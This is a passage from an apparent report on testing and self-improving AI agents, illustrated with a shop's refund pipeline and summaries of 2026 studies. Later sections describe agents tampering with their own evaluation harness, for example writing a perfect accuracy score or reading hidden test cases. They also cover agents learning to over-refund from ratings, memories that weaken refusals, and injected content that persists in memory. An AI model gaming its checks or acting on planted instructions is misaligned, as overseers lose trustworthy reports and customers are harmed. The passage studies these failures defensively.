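Past traffic also doesn't contain next month's new requests. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how useful old conversations remain by replaying WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with OpenAI's recent models. The results were useful for ordinary chat. In Williams and colleagues' version of this comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with older conversations and 1.75 with recent traffic. But for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll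 found errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. People in 2023 rarely gave chatbots this kind of work, so the old conversations seldom provoke these failures.

The shop knows about some changes in advance. Before it extends the refund window to 60 days, it can write cases for refund requests made between day 31 and day 60 and correct the expected answers in old cases. DoorDash's system can regenerate its whole dataset from current data, but Vashisht and colleagues haven't yet measured how long an improvement found on one dataset lasts as the data change.

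A test can also be wrong from the start. When Zhou and colleagues had coding assistants write evaluations for agents, only 17.5% ran and produced meaningful results on the first attempt. Adding purpose-built instructions and templates raised this to 65%. Some of the failed evaluations gave every run the same score, used invented data instead of the agent's traces, or treated the agent's own answer as the correct one. The shop can catch such errors by trying each pass condition on one outcome it knows is right and one it knows is wrong. But if the test's author has misunderstood the refund rules, both examples will contain the same misunderstanding, and only a reviewer who knows the rules can find it.

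### Held-out cases

Even a suite of correct tests becomes less informative as the shop uses it to choose edits. Suppose someone tries 20 edits that make no real difference and runs each on 100 cases. If every version gets 90% right on average, the best of the 20 will score about 95% by chance. On new cases, it would fall back to 90%.

For this reason, the shop should set some cases aside and use them only to measure the edit it has already chosen. Vashisht and colleagues divided their data this way when they used a program to shorten their agent's instructions. The program learned from failures on 302 cases and chose among versions on another 99, and the published results come from the remaining 196. With five runs per case, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from a loss of 0.7 percentage points to a gain of 2.1, so a set of about 200 cases can miss a small decline.

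The shop should divide its cases by group, keeping related cases together. If the lamp test is in the set used for editing and the coffee machine is held out, a good score on the coffee machine is weak evidence that the pipeline can handle unfamiliar failures. Holding out the newest failures is a stricter test because it resembles how the pipeline will encounter new requests. Each time someone changes the edit after seeing the held-out score, that score influences which edit the shop chooses, so after enough rounds the shop needs new cases.

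Neither set protects a rule that no case tests. During the search at DoorDash, one version of the instructions lost a passage on which store's data the agent should use. A check for harm rejected that version, but a later version inherited the deletion and passed because the check used only the cases drawn for that round. A separate check looked for the rule's text in the full instructions. The shop could similarly list its refund rules and make sure each has at least one test.

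### A cheaper subset for routine checks

Running the full suite after every small change can be expensive, especially for coding agents, whose test suites can use hundreds of millions of tokens per run. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small subset that gives nearly the same success rate as the full suite. It tests 76 ways of choosing the subset, using 31,779 recorded runs from five kinds of coding agent.

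The best method starts with the most recent full run and groups the cases by whether the agent solved them. It then removes words that reveal the result, such as "tests passed", from the traces and converts each trace into an embedding. It selects the cases closest to the center of each group, where the agent behaved most typically. A 10% subset chosen this way had a median error below 5% and reduced the tokens needed across six runs by about 90%, from 3.44 billion to 345 million.

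Most of the gain comes from the grouping, so a team that can't compute embeddings could still get much of the benefit. Drawing cases at random within groups of past successes and failures reduced the median error by 31% to 51% compared with a plain random sample. Using the embeddings lowered the average error by only another 3% to 11%. They mainly protect against an unlucky draw, since the worst error with them was 38% to 46% smaller than with one of the worst 5% of random draws.

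The method estimates a success rate, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If an edit repairs five cases and breaks five others, the rate stays the same. The method also favors typical runs, so it could leave out the lamp test, which may be far from the center of its group. Ayyad and colleagues designed the subset as a smaller check for use during development. The shop could use it that way, always adding a short list of tests from past incidents, and run the full suite only on versions it intends to put into service.

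## How agents change their own policies without retraining

Once the shop has tests, a person no longer has to write every repair. An agent can read the failed traces and propose a change to the harness, and the test results can determine whether the change stays. Researchers have built many such systems since 2025.

### What an agent can edit

Some parts of a harness affect a single customer, while others affect every future version of the pipeline. In order of reach, they are:

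| Part | Example in the refund pipeline | How long a change lasts | Who inherits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | A note that a customer moved house in May | Until something overwrites or deletes the note | Later runs that retrieve it |
| Instructions | A line on broken items in the decision agent's prompt | Until the next edit | Every later run of that agent |
| Skill document | A written procedure for subscription refunds | Until the next edit, or longer in copies | Any agent that loads it, even one with a different model |
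| Tool | Code that converts cents to dollars after each lookup | Until someone replaces the code | Every agent that calls the tool |
| Control code | A check that blocks a payment until the price is confirmed | Until someone replaces the code | Every run of the pipeline |
| Procedure that proposes edits | The prompt that tells an editing agent how to group failures | Through all later rounds of editing | Every later edit, and so every part above |

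How many tasks a skill affects also depends on how the harness loads it. According to *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), the released plugin for SkillOpt, a program that edits skill documents, puts the whole current document into every later task, whether or not the task calls for the skill. A bad sentence about lamps would then also be in the agent's context when it handled a subscription.

Code constrains an agent more tightly than text does. Shah and Kathrotia compared the two on a coding agent that often stopped before it had changed or tested anything. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar repository, these early exits rose from three to six when the agent was given a file of written rules, even though the first rule forbade them. There were no early exits when code blocked them.

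The last row of the table matters most for claims about recursive self-improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines this as a process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system for both its work and further improvement. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the defining question is whether a kept change alters how the next improvement is made. By that test, a refund agent that gains a new instruction every night wouldn't qualify if the same fixed program wrote each one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that many current systems also keep their changes without necessarily editing the procedure that produces them.

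### The propose-and-evaluate loop

Most of these systems use some version of the same loop:

```
h = current harness
repeat:
  run        try the development cases under h and keep the traces
  diagnose   group the failures by cause
  propose    write small edits, each aimed at one cause
  evaluate   rerun the cases under each edited harness
  decide     keep the edits that pass the acceptance rule
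             and log the others
  h = h with the kept edits
```

Suppose the lookup tool that returns only ten orders puts the older ones on further pages, which the lookup agent never fetches. The shop has 60 development cases, whose traces an editing agent may read, and 40 validation cases that the editing agent never sees.

1. Run: the pipeline solves 51 of the 60 development cases and 36 of the 40 validation cases.
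2. Diagnose: four of the nine failed development traces concern an order that wasn't on the first page.
3. Propose: the editing agent writes a new rule for the lookup agent. "If the list has ten orders and the customer's order isn't among them, fetch the next page."
4. Evaluate: with the rule, the pipeline solves 55 development cases and 36 validation cases.
5. Decide: the shop keeps an edit if neither score falls and at least one rises, so the rule stays.

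A broader rule, "always fetch the customer's full history", might solve 56 development cases but only 35 validation cases, because the order in question is hard to find in a long history. Each rule solves 91 cases in total, but the shop would reject the broader one.

The loop does not specify who has the final say over updates. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents that improve themselves, draws on a taxonomy with three degrees of human involvement. People may review every update, let the system edit itself but control deployment, or have no involvement. Under the same taxonomy, self-improvement is bounded if updates are kept or rejected according to fixed outside criteria, and open-ended if the system can also change the mechanisms that govern improvement. The shop's loop is bounded as long as the agent can't edit the test cases or the acceptance rule.

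### Self-Harness

In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same model carried out the tasks and wrote the edits to its harness. It could change only the parts of one configuration file that were declared editable. These covered the instructions for starting a task, carrying it out, checking the result and recovering from errors, along with memory files, skills, subagents (helpers with their own instructions) and limits on tool use. The starting harness was deliberately bare, with no skills or subagents and the limits switched off. The weights, basic tools and evaluator stayed fixed.

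The system labels each failed trace with what the evaluator rejected, what the agent did wrong, and how that behavior contributed to the failure. It groups traces only if all three labels match, because failures that look alike may need different repairs. For example, two runs may both time out, one because the agent kept repeating a failed command and the other because it was downloading a huge file. The model then receives the main groups, examples of behavior to preserve, and summaries of earlier attempts, and writes several different edits. Each edit must address one cause with as small a change as possible, and the model records the edit's expected effect and risks.

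Let $P_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the number of passes under harness $h$ on the cases that supply the traces, and $P_{\text{ho}}(h)$ the number on cases hidden from the model. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ are the changes in these numbers after an edit, the edit passes when

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0$$

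The shop applied this rule to its lookup instruction. If several edits pass in one round, the system merges them. The published algorithm doesn't test the merged version before adopting it, so edits that work separately could still conflict.

The experiments used 64 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 180 AppWorld tasks, with two attempts at each:

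| Benchmark | Model | All cases | Hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| | GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 46.0% → 52.5% | 34.8% → 40.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.5% → 41.5% | 18.2% → 39.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 52.0% → 55.5% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
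| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 48.6% → 58.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 22.5% → 52.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 44.4% → 85.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The largest gain, GLM-5's on AppWorld, came from two added instructions: to read every page of results before changing any records, and to distinguish tasks that require an action from tasks that require an answer. On Terminal-Bench, the models needed different fixes. MiniMax's harness now includes instructions to create the required output file early and to change course after 50 tool messages. Qwen had deleted its own half-finished script in one task and stopped. Its new harness responds to tool errors with a reminder to create any missing file.

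All nine pairs improved on both sets of cases, but the acceptance rule made this likely by rejecting every edit that lowered either score. The model never saw the traces of the hidden cases, so it couldn't have copied their answers into the harness. But the system used their scores to choose edits, so these cases aren't an independent test. Some gains are also very small. GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on SWE-bench is one more success in 66 attempts. A team that has already tuned its harness will probably see smaller gains, because these models started with a bare one.

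### SkillOpt's bounded edits

An agent that rewrites a whole document to fix one failure can easily delete a rule that other cases need. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) reduces this risk by limiting how many changes each round can make to a skill document.

The agent runs a batch of training tasks with the current skill. A separate optimizer model reads the successes and failures in small groups and proposes passages to add, delete or replace. It then merges these proposals, ranks them by expected benefit, and applies at most $L_t$ of them. This limit works like a learning rate, which controls how far one training step moves a network's weights, and by default it shrinks over time. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores strictly higher on a separate set of selection tasks. Otherwise, the optimizer records the rejected edits and the drop in score so it can avoid proposing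 them again. Because the optimizer writes the edits, they are self-edits only in a loose sense.

Yang and colleagues measured the results on a third set of tasks that were not used to choose the skill. In May 2026 they reported that GPT-5.5 gained an average of 23.5 points across six benchmarks. It rose from 41.8% to 80.7% on SpreadsheetBench and from 77.7% to 87.3% on the question-answering benchmark SearchQA. Much of this gain comes from having a good skill at all, since skills written by people raised the same model's average by 14.9 points. SkillOpt's advantage over them was 8.6 points, and more than half of that came from a single mathematics benchmark.

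The finished skills are only 300 to 2,000 tokens long after one to four accepted edits, so a person can read them before they are used. They also work with other models and tools. A spreadsheet skill written for GPT-5.4 helped every smaller GPT model tested, and one developed in OpenAI's Codex raised the score in Claude Code by 59.7 points.

SkillOpt was best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness that Yang and colleagues tested. *BONSAI* (IBM Research, August 2026) later reported that its method beat SkillOpt by 3.97 points, averaged over three benchmarks at the same budget. Keeping every edit that raises the score doesn't separate skills that merely fit the selection tasks from skills that are a good basis for further edits. BONSAI therefore grows a tree of versions and also takes into account how well each version's variants perform.

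### Harness-R1's trained editor

SkillOpt's optimizer is a general-purpose model with a prompt. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a nine-billion-parameter model specifically to edit harnesses. The model writes code that runs at four points: when a task starts, before the agent decides what to do, before its action takes effect, and after the result comes back. In the refund pipeline, code that runs before an action takes effect could stop a refund larger than the customer's payment.

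The training rewards the editor for what its code achieves. In a batch of $n$ tasks, let $R_i^0$ be the result of task $i$ under the original harness and $R_i^P$ the result after patch $P$. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i^P - R_i^0\right)$$

or zero if the patch is invalid. If a patch raises the number of correct refunds in a batch of ten from six to eight, for example, the reward is 0.2. The editor writes eight patches for each set of failures, and training makes patches like the better ones more likely. Only the editor's weights change, while those of the agent it edits stay fixed.

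In August 2026, the patches raised the average success rate of a Qwen3.5-9B agent from 44.3% to 53.6% on three benchmarks covering online shopping, household tasks and database work. Much larger models, guided only by a prompt, did worse as editors. The best, GLM-5.2, raised the agent's success rate to 48.8%, and GPT-5.5 raised it to 47.9%. This fits with experiments cited by Shah and Kathrotia, in which mid-sized models wrote edits about as useful as those from frontier models.

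These scores come from rerunning the same batches of tasks whose failures the editor had read. In a stricter test, the editor saw ten failures per benchmark and wrote one patch, which Shao and colleagues applied to the other 1,270 tasks. The success rate rose by an average of 8.9 points over three repetitions, but it fell by 4.3 points when a prompted Qwen3.5-397B was the editor. The trained editor also wrote new patches for twenty agents it hadn't seen in training, and each agent's average success rate rose.

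### Agents that rewrite their own code

In Self-Harness, the model proposes edits while running under its current harness, and SkillOpt's optimizer keeps notes on which kinds of edit have worked. Earlier edits can therefore influence later ones in both systems, but neither system changes the human-written procedure for producing and testing edits.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, lets a coding agent rewrite its own program, including the tools it uses to edit files. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help, but it relies on tests instead of proofs. The system picks an agent from an archive and has it modify a copy of its own code, then runs the new agent on programming tasks and can add it to the archive. Because the archive keeps more than the best version, an agent with a mediocre score can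 later produce a better descendant.

Because the agent's task is programming, getting better at the task can also make it better at editing itself. A more precise file-editing tool, which such systems have found, helps with both. The developers reported in May 2025 that the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. Newer models have exceeded that score without self-editing. In the Self-Harness experiments, GLM-5 solved 52% of the SWE-bench cases with the bare starting harness, though on a different sample of cases.

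A refund agent wouldn't benefit in the same way, since being good at refund decisions doesn't make it good at rewriting code. *Hyperagents* (March 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than programming. It puts the agent that does the task and the agent that writes new versions into a single, fully editable program. In the shop's case, one edit might make the decision agent compare prices with the catalog. Another might make the editing agent read ten failed traces instead of one before proposing a change. This second edit would affect refunds only indirectly, by changing how all later edits are made.

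Preventing an agent from modifying its evaluator is more important when the agent can change its own policy, because some self-improving agents have raised their scores by weakening the tests.

### Transfer to new tasks

The tests by Yang and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues are good evidence that harness edits can help on unfamiliar tasks of the same kind. Shah and Kathrotia's experiment also included an unfamiliar repository. Their optimizer developed a harness for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 cases from one software project, then froze it and tested it on 20 other cases from that project and 20 from a different one. They also transferred the finished harnesses to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon:

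| Harness | Solved by Flash | Tokens per task | Solved by Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 of 40 | 114,800 | 4 of 40 |
| Written rules only | 1 of 40 | 60,500 | 6 of 40 |
| Full rewrite without validation | 17 of 40 | 451,600 | 12 of 40 |
| One part at a time, with validation | 16 of 40 | 46,700 | 15 of 40 |

Shah and Kathrotia conclude that careful modular editing outperforms a full rewrite. On Flash, the modular version cost less but solved one task fewer than the rewrite. On Argon it solved three more, which is too small a difference to settle the question. Both code-based harnesses clearly beat the starting harness, but that one solved only 5% of the tasks, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

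Gains from unrestricted editing can also fail to transfer to other tasks. Shah and Kathrotia describe experiments in which unrestricted editing produced the highest score on the development tasks but almost no gain on other benchmarks, and more than doubled the number of tokens per task.

Many studies don't test for this problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% reported results on tasks that were not used to choose the edits, and only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested each outcome. An LLM did most of the classification. In a random sample classified by people, the figures were 45% and 14%, so the true rates may be lower.

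Chen and colleagues also show why a series of accepted edits isn't evidence of progress. Suppose a loop keeps any edit that beats the current score, and none of the edits makes a real difference. The first still has a one-in-two chance of scoring higher by luck, the second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. After 25 such edits, the loop will have accepted 2.9 on average.

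### Whether the gains compound

If a better agent also writes better edits, each round of editing could in principle improve the agent more than the last. Rising scores alone can't show that this is happening. Suppose the shop's editing agent raises the success rate by two percentage points in January and, after rewriting its own procedure several times, by five in June. The editing agent may have improved, or the pipeline's remaining faults may have been easier to fix in June.

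Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test to distinguish the two explanations. The shop would give the January and June editing agents the same starting harness and the same budget, then compare the resulting pipelines on new cases. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four made such a comparison. Showing that gains compound takes more than one swap test, because the advantage has to grow over time. Shao and colleagues leave compounding gains to future work, and Harness-R1 doesn't carry patches over from one batch to the next.

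*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey posted in September and not yet peer-reviewed, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It finds that existing studies don't establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Even if an editor improves, its progress may not accelerate. If a 10% better agent writes edits that make the next version 5% better, that version's edits add 2.5%, and the gains keep halving, the total gain is about 20%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model such feedback loops across all of AI development, not just harness editing. In their model, whether progress accelerates depends on how strongly each step in a loop responds to the one before, with the strengths of these responses multiplied together. Their rough calculation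 suggests that the loops aren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

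## What goes wrong when agents write their own policies

An agent's edit to its own policy can raise a test score and still make the pipeline worse. The score may omit something important, the edit may change how the program calculates the score, or the agent may have learned from text that an attacker supplied. Because the edit lasts, a single mistake can affect every later customer.

### Learning from good ratings

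Suppose the shop asks customers to rate each reply, and the decision agent keeps a memory of the cases that earned five stars, which it uses to guide later decisions. Of the 200 daily requests, the agent correctly refunds 120 and refuses 80. If 90% of the customers who get a refund give five stars, but only 10% of the others do, the memory gains 108 refunds and 8 refusals a day. Refunds then make up 93% of the cases in memory, although only 60% of requests qualify for one under the rules. The agent therefore learns to refund too readily, even though every decision in its memory was correct.

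Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call cases like this misevolution, where an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harmful behavior. They wrote 40 test cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions with feedback, then a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that matched past successes but harmed the user or the business. Without the history, none of the seven models tested ever did so. In one medical case, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

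The researchers wrote these histories, so the 60% measures how readily models follow a misleading pattern, not how often one arises. In a second experiment, such a pattern formed without their help while an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds. The researchers gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds, and its behavior was stable until it suddenly became unsafe at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. The experiment covered one simulated scenario with few test requests, so it is evidence that such a habit can form, but not of how soon it would form in a real shop.

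Memory can also weaken a model's refusals without any misleading ratings. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and summarized what it had learned as strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The experiment only compared contexts with and without the strategies, so we can't tell whether their content mattered or whether any long text about coding would have had the same effect. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised refusals to only 66.9%.

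Shao and colleagues also found that models became less safe after training on data or tasks the models had generated themselves. In the experiment that tracked this over time, safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden change in the refund agent. But the training changed the models' weights, so these results aren't evidence about agents that edit only their harness.

### Unsafe tools that stay in use

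An agent that writes a tool for one task may later use it on another task where it is unsafe. In one example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, and later used it on medical records, where the remaining ages and postal codes could still identify patients.

Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. In the second, a careless tool could cause a security problem. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the runs were unsafe. (The rate of over 76% in the paper's introduction is for the worst model, GPT-4o.) The tool was faulty in 34.5% of runs, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. Checking only the tool's code would therefore miss almost half of the unsafe runs.

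A skeptic could reply that language models often write insecure code, whether or not they edit their own harness. The experiment has no comparison group that wrote new code for every task, so it can't show that reuse makes unsafe runs more common. But reuse does make a fault last longer. If the shop's lookup agent saves a faulty tool, every later request that needs the tool will run the same faulty code.

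Agents were even less careful with other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. When they asked that model to judge each project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time. Much of the failure therefore came from not checking whether the code was safe.

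A change to control code can have a similar effect. AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, developed one for coding that made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing in the workflow looked unsafe. The combining step could favor a more detailed attempt, which for a harmful request could be the more dangerous one.

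### Harness tampering

In these experiments the agents did their tasks badly or unsafely. An agent that can edit its own harness may also be able to change how its work is measured. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a large and mostly harmless edit in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it. The paper defines harness tampering as an edit that makes an agent appear better without improving it, or that breaks a rule protecting the integrity of the process.

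They classify each case in two ways. The first is the job that the affected part of the harness does: running a version of the agent, evaluating it, selecting which version to keep, recording results, or passing material on to later rounds. The second is the obligation that the edit violates. In the refund pipeline, the seven obligations might fail like this:

| Obligation | Example of a violation |
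|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The test counts polite letters as correct refunds |
| Representational fidelity | The log records 95% when the tests gave 88% |
| Procedural integrity | The test program skips the second of two required runs |
| Authorization and access | The editing agent reads the hidden validation cases |
| Protected artifacts and state | An edit rewrites the locked answer key |
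| Provenance | The log credits a new version with an old version's result |
| Completeness | The test program leaves out the subscription cases |

To test how well language models can detect tampering, Wang and colleagues needed edits with known labels, so they took real edits from three self-improving systems and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of small changes. Both changes in a pair were for the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one violated an obligation. For example, where a program saves a score, the harmful version might write 1.0 and the harmless one round the real score to two decimals.

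Claude Opus 5 was right in 90.4% of cases when the researchers pointed out the lines to judge. Searching a whole edit was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless changes, while GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%. The researchers used Luna for the real audit because the whole test cost about $8 with Luna and $244 with Sol.

Luna was applied to the published records of five systems: AFlow, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), HyperAgents, ADAS and ScientistOne. ADAS searches for better agent designs written as code. ScientistOne, an automated research system, is a borderline case because it edits the files for its task but not its own harness. Luna flagged at least one edit in 84.6% of ADAS's iterations, 73.6% of HyperAgents', 63.1% of DGM's, 29.6% of ScientistOne's and 18.3% of AFlow's.

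### How far the auditor's errors could change the rates

Luna's error rates apply to single planted changes, while the published rates count whole iterations, each of which can contain many changes. A rough model can connect the two. Suppose every iteration contains $m$ harmless changes that look as suspicious as the planted ones, and a tampered iteration also contains one harmful change. If Luna's errors are independent, a clean iteration avoids a flag with probability $0.937^m$, and a tampered one with probability $0.251 \times 0.937^m$. If $A$ is the share of iterations that Luna flags, the share that really contain tampering is

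$$T = \frac{1}{0.749}\left(1 - \frac{1-A}{0.937^m}\right)$$

The table gives $T$ for three values of $m$, with results below 0% set to 0% and those above 100% set to 100%. The approximate number of iterations is calculated from the total and average numbers of findings.

| System | Iterations | Flagged | $T$ if $m = 0$ | $T$ if $m = 5$ | $T$ if $m = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
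| HyperAgents | 450 | 73.6% | 98% | 85% | 66% |
| DGM | 141 | 63.1% | 84% | 65% | 39% |
| ScientistOne | 54 | 29.6% | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| AFlow | 115 | 18.3% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The findings for AFlow and ScientistOne could therefore all be false alarms. About three suspicious-looking harmless changes per iteration would produce AFlow's rate, and between five and six would produce ScientistOne's. DGM would need about 15 per iteration, HyperAgents about 20 and ADAS about 29, so tampering is probably common in these three systems. Ordinary edits should also cause fewer false alarms than the planted harmless changes, which were designed to resemble tampering. But Luna belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the planted tampering, and it may be worse at recognizing tampering that arises naturally.

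The definition of "tampering" doesn't consider whether the agent meant to mislead anyone or whether the edit raised its score, so a log that credits a result to the wrong version counts even if it is an innocent mistake. The audit doesn't measure how much of each system's reported improvement would disappear without the flagged edits. The breakdown by category is even less reliable, because in the planted tests Luna found the tampering and named the right obligation in only 46.0% of cases.

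Flagged edits often survived. The final best agents contained an average of 5.2 flagged edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, and some of these edits dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. A flagged edit can survive because the same version also contained a real improvement, so its survival isn't evidence that it helped that version win.

### Rare cases that the average hides

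A bad edit can raise even an accurate score if the score averages over common and rare cases. Suppose six of the shop's 200 daily requests show signs of fraud, and the decision agent should send those to an employee. It sends all six, but also 14 legitimate requests, so it is right on 186 requests, or 93%. An edit that tells the agent to decide every case itself makes it wrong only on the six suspicious requests. Its score rises to 97%, but employees no longer see any of the suspected fraud.

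*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard et al., 2026) reports a similar collapse at Massachusetts General Hospital. The researchers' program, Pythia, starts with only a symptom's name and repeatedly rewrites the prompt that a language model uses to find that symptom in doctors' notes. Pythia broadens the prompt if the model misses too many cases and narrows it if the model raises too many false alarms. The researchers used 200 notes to develop each prompt and another 200 to validate it.

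The rarest symptom was brain fog after COVID, which appeared in 3% of notes, or about six in 200. Over seven rounds, the share of these cases that the model found in the validation notes swung between 100% and 0%. In the third and sixth rounds it found none, although 95% to 97% of its answers were correct. A single note changes the share by about 17 percentage points, so the small sample explains part of the swing.

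The F1 score reveals such failures better than accuracy because it combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct. The table shows F1 scores on the validation notes. The last column is from a version where a "guiding agent" instructed Pythia to try another direction whenever results failed to improve.

| Symptom | Share of notes | First round | Seventh round | Best with guiding agent |
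|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

All three scores were lower at the end than at the beginning. The score for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, fell more than the score for chest pain, which doesn't fit Cagan and colleagues' conclusion that scores fall more for rarer symptoms.

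The guiding agent did harm mainly on brain fog. Its best prompt scored 0.47 on the development notes and zero on the validation notes, so it had overfitted to the few cases in the development set. The researchers got better results by running all seven rounds and then choosing the prompt with the best development score, but this selected the first round's prompt for every symptom, so stopping after one round would have given the same results. The reported 331% improvement on brain fog is relative to a word list that flagged every note.

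*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from Massachusetts General Hospital, draws a much broader lesson, which is to let a chaotic process run and then pick the best outcome. This account also says the guiding agent made the swings larger, but the paper reports that they became smaller on the development notes. The experiment used one 2024 model and 400 notes, which is too little to support a general rule for self-improving agents.

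Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide independent support for the underlying problem in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, which used automatically rewritten prompts on logic puzzles about who is lying. The right answer is occasionally "unknown", but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave that answer too often. One of the best prompts included the false rule that the puzzles always have definite answers. This raised the score because the model gave up less often on the puzzles that do have one. A model acting as critic had produced the rule after misjudging a puzzle itself. When the system used the correct answers instead of a critic, it typically wrote gentler and more accurate instructions, but these produced lower scores.

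Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking". A validation set wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because the same false rule scores well on a set with few "unknown" answers.

### A planted memory that outlives the attack

An attacker can exploit an agent's ability to learn. A hidden instruction in a customer's message might mislead the decision agent once, but its effect normally ends with the session. If the agent saves something from the message in its memory or in a skill, the effect can return in later sessions without further action by the attacker.

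Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, tested 40 attack scenarios while comparing two open-source agent frameworks. In Hermes, which is built around self-editing, all 40 pieces of planted content persisted, and the security scanner blocked only one attack. These two results must measure slightly different things, since blocked content shouldn't persist.

The researchers chose the scenarios, so the 100% isn't the chance that a real attack would succeed. Planted content also does no harm until the agent retrieves and acts on it. Lin and colleagues also argue that self-editing agents have no fixed part a defense could rely on, because the agent can change even its own checks. This is true of some designs, but not of a pipeline like the shop's, where the agent can't edit the test cases or the acceptance rule.

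Saved content can cause lasting harm even when it isn't malicious. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, points out that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than its source intended. Suppose a manager lets the decision agent refund a loyal customer 45 days after delivery, as a one-time favor, and the agent saves a note about it. A month later, the editing agent turns the note into an instruction to allow loyal customers refunds up to 45 days after delivery, and later still a skill document extends this to all customers.

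If the shop then deletes the original note, the instruction and the skill remain. Chen and colleagues explain that one successful route is enough to demonstrate an attack, but a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the content could still have an effect. They found little research on repairing these later copies or on testing whether a problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

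The shop could instead restore the whole harness from a backup made before the agent saved the note. This would also remove the instruction and the skill, but the shop would lose any useful edits made since the backup. The shop would need to know when the problem began, and restoring its own harness wouldn't remove the skill from other pipelines that had already copied it.

### Goals that change after deployment

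So far the harm has come from bad habits, false records and planted content. Some AI safety researchers worry that continual learning, in which an agent keeps learning from its work after release, could also change the agent's goals. The evidence for some parts of their argument is much stronger than for others.

The argument begins with incentives. Before release, a developer can choose the tasks a model trains on and remove those that reward dishonesty. After release, the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. People change in similar ways, as when someone who bills by the hour becomes less honest about how long a task took. The refund experiment supports this part of the argument with respect to behavior, since good ratings taught the agent to give unjustified refunds. It isn't evidence of a lasting change in the model's goals, because the weights stayed the same and the unsafe habit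 depended on what was in the memory.

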